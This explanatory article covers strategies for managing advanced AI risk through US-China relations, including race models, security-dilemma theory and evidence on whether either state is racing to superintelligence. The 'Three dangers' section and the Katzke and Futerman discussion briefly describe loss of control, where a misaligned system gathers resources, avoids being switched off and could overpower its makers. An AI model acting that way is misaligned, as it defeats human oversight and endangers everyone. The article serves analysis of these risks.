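# Relations with Rival States in Strategies for Managing Advanced AI Risk

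## What does it mean to manage AI risk through relations with rival states?

Managing AI risk through relations with rival states means trying to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by influencing what another, mistrusted government does with it. A rival state is one that another government treats as a threat to its security. The most important rivals here are the United States and China, which lead the world in AI development and both have nuclear weapons. A government may try to hold its rival back, deter it from certain projects, calm its fears or strike a bargain with it. It may also decide that the rival's behaviour is too hard to change and focus its efforts at home. The choice depends partly on what AI will be able to do and partly on whether a rival that looks hostile is greedy or afraid, which has long been hard to tell in international politics.

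### The AI in question

Most of the debate concerns systems more capable than those in use today. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a higher bar for AGI, which must cover every cognitive domain. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts put a 50% chance on AI being able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived.

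Governments care about AGI largely because it might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its preferred outcomes on all other actors and to keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning for why AGI might provide such an advantage. AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together could greatly speed up economic and technical progress. Some of that work would go into building better AI, so progress might feed on itself in an "intelligence explosion". The owner's economic and technological lead would then give it a military lead.

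Each step is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead, or point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. But if leaders believe that the loser of an AI race will be at the winner's mercy, they will treat a rival's AI programme as a threat to their own survival, whether or not they are right.

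Even the people who test the best systems are uncertain how close those systems have come. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that models are quickly improving at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that another METR study that month estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading US developer, were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a wide range of roughly 1.3 to 3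 times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks suggest.

### Three dangers

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems, could happen without any rivalry between states. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, which leaves them largely ignorant of why the system behaves that way. A very capable system with the wrong goals, whatever they were, would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Getting AI to pursue what its designers intend is known as the alignment problem. Rivalry matters mainly because it encourages haste and secrecy. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research and make it harder for the racers to work on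 it together. Each government also has an interest in its rival's caution, since a system that escaped control in one country could harm people in every other.

War between states is the more familiar danger. AI could speed up military decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might each enter a confrontation believing they would win. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, because the rival could not credibly promise not to use that advantage (war scholars call this the commitment problem). The danger is more concrete in Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States.

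Another risk is domination, in which one state uses AI to impose its will on the rest. Here the rivalry itself is the danger, not just something that makes it worse. Chinese officials have no less reason to fear domination than American officials do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and wanted the United States to develop it before China. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States.

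A measure against one of these dangers can make another worse. If a government slows its own developers to guard against loss of control, it may believe it is making domination by a faster rival more likely. If it attacks the rival's data centres to prevent domination, it risks war. Much of the disagreement over strategy comes from how people rank these dangers. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead, part of which it could use for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than losing to China, so they want to avoid racing for such a lead.

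### Who counts as an adversary, and for whom

The US Commerce Department has listed both China and Russia as "foreign adversaries" in its technology rules since 2021, but the two pose different problems for Washington in AI. Chinese developers compete with American ones, though analysts dispute how far behind they are, while Russia matters more as a nuclear power and as China's partner. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge.

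Chinese officials and American supporters of chip export limits disagree about who is threatening whom. Xi Jinping told political advisers in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China, and Chinese officials see the limits as part of that effort. Supporters of the limits in Washington regard them as protection against a hostile power. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it imperative for the United States and its allies to win the AI race.

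Most of the literature deals with the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this focus to a widespread judgement that a confrontation between nuclear-armed powers poses the greatest risk of catastrophe. Habit also plays a part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, shows how often scholars use Cold War ideas such as arms races and stability between two rival powers. These ideas fit the United States and China better than they fit a large group of smaller states.

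A focus on great-power conflict may be too narrow. Kempkey and colleagues argue that civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could draw in the great powers, spread dangerous capabilities to terrorists and perhaps encourage the careless use of AI. They question the assumption that smaller wars matter much less, but because they don't estimate the risk from great-power conflict, they don't show how the two compare.

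The literature also tends to discuss the US and China from the American side, with many more proposals for how Washington should handle Beijing than for how Beijing should handle Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that people who recommend racing to AGI most often have the US government in mind as the racer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats deterrence as a way to reduce hostile actions against US AI assets. Leading US technology companies and their executives have also shaped the debate, often by citing China as a reason to build faster or regulate less. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, concludes that the story of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is a claim about who tells the story, and China's private intentions could still differ from its public conduct.

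### Five strategies

A government that worries about a rival's AI can constrain the rival, deter it, reassure it, reach an agreement with it, or reduce risk at home whatever the rival does.

A state constrains a rival by limiting what it can do, as the United States does when it restricts sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. It deters a rival by threatening to punish an action or make it fail. In 2025, for example, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks AI dominance. A state reassures a rival by trying to reduce its fear, as the United States did during the Cold War when it decided to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In an agreement, each side restrains itself in exchange for the other's restraint, as both would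 under a verified moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A state reduces risk at home when it funds alignment research or regulates its own developers without waiting for other states to act.

The boundaries are not sharp. A government that publishes its alignment research makes its own developers safer, and it may also reassure a rival and give the rival's developers something they can use. Racing combines a form of constraint with a refusal to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racer as an actor whose main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before the others. They derive two priorities from that aim, avoiding anything that slows one's own developers and trying to slow competitors' developers.

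The strategies can also work against each other. Chip restrictions are attractive largely because they need no cooperation from the rival, but they may use up the goodwill that a later agreement would require. Deterrence has a similar problem. *AI Security Priorities* advises calibrating public messages so that the United States shows resolve without exposing its vulnerabilities, and lists the security dilemma among the tensions to manage.

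### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis (1978) gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. This happens often between countries but rarely within one, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy that could do this could also seize German colonies and trade, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain intended it to.

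Jervis illustrated the difficulty with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. If all the hunters work together, they catch a stag and eat well, which is what each wants most. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit himself, so suspicion alone can break up the hunt. States are in a worse position than the hunters, because no authority stands above them to enforce a bargain and because a government that is peaceful now may not be so later.

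Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, by cooperating while the other side does not, drives the dilemma most strongly. States that could survive being cheated can wait and see. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centred on whether the US was such a state. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while a supporter warned, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." This fear would be greatest if cheating could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, because the cheated state would get no second chance. Beliefs about the power of AGI therefore directly affect whether rivals can cooperate.

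Jervis also noticed how easily planners overlook the cooperative outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might. Arguments for an AI race can overlook the same possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they reject that certainty, partly because a state's own conduct affects its opponent's.

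### Opposite advice about the same rival

Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), contrasts two explanations of how states get into avoidable wars. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of lecture notes for a foreign-policy course, compares the two.

In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes its rival expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The government concludes that it was too lenient and punishes the rival further, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions in the hope of goodwill, but the rival infers that pressure works and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes its threats and pushes too far. (This model is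 a theory about how wars begin and is distinct from deterrence as a strategy.) A government that accepts the spiral model will favour conciliation, while one that accepts the deterrence model will refuse to yield.

Suppose the United States tightens its chip restrictions and China responds by spending heavily on its own AI programme. An official who uses the spiral model sees a frightened state reacting to pressure, and recommends reassurance before the next round. A colleague who uses the deterrence model sees a state that wanted dominance all along, and warns that any loosening will look like weakness. The spending can't settle their disagreement, because both of them expected it. Chinese officials face the same problem when they judge American motives. An offer of restraint from China might calm American leaders if they are building fast out of fear, but would only help them win if they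 are after dominance.

Governments tend to settle the question in their own favour. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, which Jervis quotes, Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty, just as only burglars have reason to fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of guilt. The MIT notes give psychological and political explanations for this habit. Leaders underestimate how threatening their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them and assume that the other side knows this. National histories that leave out past wrongs also make a rival's grievances harder to understand.

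The notes also list conditions under which each model is the better guide, and for AI these do not all favour the same model. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong and when what is conceded would help it take more later. China is strong, and advanced chips would plausibly help it in this way, which favours firmness. But Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

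States have made both mistakes. Jervis suggests that France may have fed the German hostility it feared by demanding a great deal of security in the 1920s. In the 1930s, Britain was determined not to repeat the errors it blamed for the First World War, and it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A government also can't count on a rival's conduct to reveal its motives in time. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Western leaders took the North Korean attack of 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems clear that he approved the attack only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist.

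For a government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces, Jervis recommends an unambiguously defensive posture, safeguards in case the other side takes advantage, and a readiness to answer both friendship and hostility in kind. These steps help when mistrust is the main obstacle, but much less in what he calls a "deep" security dilemma. In that case, both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but they cannot both be made safe, for instance because each feels secure only with the larger army. Even if neither wanted to dominate the other, Washington and Beijing would face such a dilemma if each came to believe that only the state with the more advanced AI would be safe.

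## Why might a rival's behaviour limit how careful a state can be?

A government that wants its AI developers to go slowly has to consider what its rival will do in the meantime. The argument for putting rivals at the centre of AI strategy runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give a large advantage to the state that develops it first.
2. Care costs time, because testing a system thoroughly and releasing it in stages delays the next one.
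3. A rival that skips this care gains ground and may finish first.
4. The amount of care a state can afford therefore depends on how much care its rival takes.

If this is right, no government can ensure that its own AI is safe through domestic law alone. But the premises are uncertain. Latecomers sometimes profit from a pioneer's work, and a state that rushes could cause accidents that turn the public against AI and stall its progress. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) from the American research organisation RAND, lists both possibilities among the things that would change its results. Slowing down may also improve safety less than people hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that some supporters of racing think alignment research advances mainly by studying more capable systems, so slowing AI development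 would slow alignment research too.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a simple mathematical model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

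The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The stronger team will win, but it can't be as safe as it likes, because the weaker one could cut its own precautions and overtake it. The safest level the leader can hold is:

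leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The weaker team could then match the leader only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. It prefers winning with almost a 10% chance of avoiding disaster to a defeat it considers as bad as disaster.

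If enmity halves to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. To overtake, the weaker team would have to cut its safety to about 0.4. It has no reason to try, because a 40% chance of a victory worth 1 is no better than an 80% chance of a rival's victory worth 0.5.

The danger fell by two-thirds between the two cases because the teams minded losing less, with no improvement in anyone's technology. This is why the model matters for relations between states. The paper gives all teams the same enmity, but the calculation depends on the weaker team's enmity, since that team is the one with a reason to cut corners. A leading state could therefore make itself safer by giving its rival less to fear from defeat. It could get the same safety by doubling its lead to 0.8, but the two approaches can conflict. If a government increased its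 lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but raised its rival's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 in the process, its safety would fall from 0.8 to about 0.63.

These results assume that the first AI settles everything, so nobody can catch up later. They also assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that the teams choose separately and can't bargain. The 60% figure further assumes that leaders think defeat is as bad as disaster. A state that would rather lose to its rival than see humanity go extinct has an enmity below 1, however much it dislikes that rival. The model is useful for identifying which changes make a race more dangerous, but it has no real units, so nobody can convert a lead of six months or a million chips into a value like 0.4 and use it to estimate the danger of the actual race.

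Adding competitors can also raise the risk. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A bargain between the United States and China would therefore do less good if other states or companies were close behind.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when rivals know more about each other. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has a reason to hurry that it would otherwise lack. At lower enmity, public knowledge can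 be safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is never worse than either.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study the same trade-off between safety and performance for states that adopt a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. Whether Washington should want Beijing to know exactly how good American AI is may therefore depend on the size of the gap, which is disputed.

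A race is more decisive when a small lead in performance does more to improve a state's chance of winning, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If a lead of a few weeks could decide the race, as some people expect during an intelligence explosion, every week spent on testing would carry a serious risk of defeat. If states could stay behind for years without losing much, they would have time to be careful. Some pursuers also don't force the leader to hurry. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable.

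### When both sides would suffer

Abraham and colleagues model the choice between care and speed as a game in which two countries each choose either baseline development or accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. In the game, one country is certain to develop AGI first, and it gets a larger benefit than the other. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm that represents catastrophes such as a loss of control.

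They leave the values open. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Two countries that make the same choice have an equal chance of coming first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has only a 25% chance. If the shared cost is small, say 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's given first:

| Shared cost of 1 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
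|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, although both could have had 6. A promise to be careful would be worth little, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

If the shared cost rises to 3, the game changes:

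| Shared cost of 3 | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now a country whose rival is careful does better by being careful too. Mutual care is therefore stable, but mutual acceleration is also stable because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating. This is the stag hunt that Jervis used to illustrate the security dilemma. The game becomes a stag hunt when the shared loss exceeds the gain a country could expect from accelerating alone, which is 2 in this example.

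Cooperation is possible in a stag hunt, but it can still be difficult. With a shared cost of 3, a country should be careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be. With a cost of 20, it needs to be only 10% sure. Cooperation also requires both governments to recognise the danger. The RAND model assumes that they assess it in the same way, but if one government believes the first table and its rival believes the second, the government that believes the first will accelerate, and its rival will see this and follow.

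In a version of the model with many rounds, the countries also earn ordinary returns from AI until one of them develops AGI. When the temptation to accelerate outweighs the shared cost, as in the first table, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. If the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is 10%, countries need to earn only about 0.11 more per round from careful development than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, they need to earn 1 more. This favours negotiating early. When the shared cost outweighs the temptation, the case for care gets stronger as AGI gets closer, because the danger is closer too.

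*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple rule for how likely a catastrophe would have to be to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. The rule applies to states deciding whether to build superintelligence at all. If losing control would be as bad as winning is good, the probability of losing control must exceed 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if losing control would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad.

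In the forum post's model, the fear of losing does not affect this threshold, because a state whose rival has stopped has nobody to lose to. Only the hope of winning could tempt it to continue. In the RAND model, careful countries keep developing AGI and one of them still comes second, so a fear of coming second adds to the temptation. A verified halt would therefore remove the fear of defeat while it lasted, but an agreement to race more carefully would leave much of that fear in place.

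*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. Based on expert surveys, it assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and it compares how bad that catastrophe would be with how good a safe victory would be. By its formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest would race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each would pause only if it expected the other to. Above that, each would pause whatever the other did. The RAND model rules out this last outcome because it assumes that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so the other can't reduce the harm by holding back.

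Another outcome arises when one state is ahead. With a modest lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader will pause regardless of its rival once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The state behind will not join it until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses while its rival races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion", and it is what opponents of a unilateral pause fear.

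Roussel and colleagues' model probably makes pausing look easier than it would be. In the model, a state that "pauses" stays in the race at maximum safety, and someone still wins without any risk of catastrophe. A real moratorium would postpone the prize for everyone. The results also depend heavily on how uncertain it is who would win. When Roussel and colleagues double that uncertainty, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

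### A lead to spend on safety

American supporters of racing have mostly tried to increase the lead rather than reduce the hostility. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy lead as a safety margin that would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment. He thought a safety treaty "fanciful". In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he reasoned that once both governments understood AI well enough to take its dangers seriously, they would also understand that economic and military predominance was at stake. In a tight race, he thought, either could too easily break the treaty and rush to superintelligence.

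Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a similar view of the rivalry that year. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without an equal. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.

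Aschenbrenner's argument is consistent with the race model in one respect, since a larger lead lets the leader be safer. But a lead helps only if the government is willing to use it to slow down, and leaders who have described defeat as a threat to national survival may find it hard to stop while they are ahead. They would also need to know how large their lead was. On one estimate, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted, but it could catch up sooner by stealing the leader's models. Trying to get ahead may also increase the rival's fear, which directly reduces safety in the race model.

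By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for a slower pace. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for anyone else. This fits the argument about rivals, because admitting evaluators probably slows a company only a little, while slowing down alone could leave it far behind.

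President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. He also said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, and by the end of the month he had vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press.

In the payoff tables, Trump's slogan corresponds to a large prize for coming first and no shared harm. A president who believed it would see a prisoner's dilemma and accelerate. Chinese leaders who thought he meant it would also have reason to accelerate, even if they feared losing control of AI. Whether China is racing is a separate question. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about how governments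 see the danger, and point to opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes that several states have founded since 2023. These do show growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still value winning more than safety.

### Does the argument for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the main assumptions of those who support racing. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. They argue that, if these assumptions are true, racing is too dangerous to be worth it.

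A race could lead to war. If a US project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might hold back if they did not understand what was happening, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. They might also hold back because they did not know about the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide something so large. Or they might hold back because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead large enough to leave time for extra safety work might also provoke an attack.

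A project that avoided war could still fail if its makers lost control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both more likely and worse if AI could give one state a decisive advantage, as the case for racing assumes. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, and no state would gain such an advantage. The case for racing therefore also assumes a sudden leap in capability, which would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. And a system able to defeat every army in the world would be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it.

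Winning the race would also make a coup much easier, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Winning might therefore destroy liberal democracy, even if the purpose of racing was to protect it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt. On this view, the two states need assurance about each other more than they need punishments.

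Their own example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from danger alone, because a state can see a race as extremely dangerous and still think that holding back is more dangerous. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and gives itself a 10% chance of losing control. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the United States can bring its estimate of the Chinese risk below 10%.

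Their argument is most convincing for states that want only to be safe. Such a state gains nothing from winning if its rival has stopped, so even a small risk of disaster is a reason to stop too. But a state that also wants supremacy might accept some risk to get it, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Trump's slogan sound like more than a wish for safety, or at least a Chinese official could easily hear them that way. The danger to democracy also gives American leaders a reason for restraint that China's leaders lack, since they have no liberal democracy to lose, although they might fear that whoever ran the project could overthrow them.

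Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about how much trust the two sides need, arguing that verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. Their argument leaves out the danger of trusting a rival wrongly, which the assumption of decisive advantage increases along with the danger of a race. If being careful while the rival accelerates meant permanent subjugation, so that its value in the second payoff table fell from 1 to −9, a country would need to be about 92% sure of its rival's restraint before it held back, instead of 67%.

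How much this matters depends on whether racing back would help. If a mutual race would almost certainly end in war or a loss of control, a state that discovered its rival was cheating would gain little by racing too, and being cheated would be only slightly worse than a mutual race. Changing the value of a mutual race from 3 to −8 reduces the confidence each country needs to 50%. Aschenbrenner thought the United States could win such a race and survive it. Katzke and Futerman think it probably could not, which is largely why they can recommend an agreement that he considered too easy to break.

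## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

The case for racing to build AGI assumes that someone else is racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this assumption alongside three others: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage. If China has no plan to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to build it first.

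Public evidence to late 2026 shows that the United States and China are competing intensely in AI, but neither government appears to be racing to build superintelligence. The companies that come closest to doing so are American, and they compete mainly with each other. However, China's interest in very advanced AI is growing, and outsiders can't tell what its leaders privately want.

### One word for three contests

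An "AI race" can mean a commercial contest, in which companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Signs of this include price cuts, stock market listings and companies competing as hard with domestic rivals as with foreign ones. The term can also mean a contest to adopt AI, in which governments try to spread it through factories, hospitals and offices. A government with that aim would set targets for AI use, help small firms get computing power and promote its technology abroad.

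In a state-led race to superintelligence, by contrast, each government would make building it before its rival a national priority. It would probably gather scarce chips and researchers into a few projects, spend enormous sums on them, keep the work secret and accept dangers it would otherwise avoid.

Only this last contest has a point at which one side wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no GDP race, because no level of output counts as winning, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would. A country that is slow to adopt AI may become poorer than its rival, but it can catch up later, so it has less reason to take desperate risks. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that which country is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition. He writes that Americans tend to define it as a race to AGI.

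### What Washington wants

The clearest official call for a race is still the US-China commission's 2024 proposal of a Manhattan Project for AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret with government money, so copying it closely would mean a fully state-led race. But the commission can only advise, and private companies still build the leading American systems.

Some officials in the Biden administration held similar views. Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate permanently. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials returned to the subject of China.

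The Trump administration still describes AI as a race, but the goal is now for American companies to dominate the world market. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for achieving this largely through worldwide adoption of American technology, and at home through fewer regulations, faster construction of infrastructure and more government purchases of AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of racing.

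Official US statements in 2026 were mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In September, Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China (Mint, *China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026). But he also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and after meeting Xi Jinping in November he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

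In Congress, both parties talk about winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in which the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". David Feith also said that America must win when he testified to a congressional committee in favour of chip export controls. These statements could refer to any of the three contests, so they are weak evidence that American politicians want a race to superintelligence in particular.

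American companies do want AGI, and are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to get it. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, the AI governance researcher quoted earlier, concludes in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the existing race to AGI is between companies, most of them headquartered in the US. This may not reassure Chinese officials, who would probably expect the US government to take control of a superintelligence built by an American company, or at least to benefit from it, whatever the government had originally intended.

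### What Beijing says it wants

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of a race date from then. China's later plans are mostly about adoption. The AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it.

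China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that many countries can use at once. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean widely useful software. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

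In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The government has also not tried to centralise computing power, a step Liu considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI.

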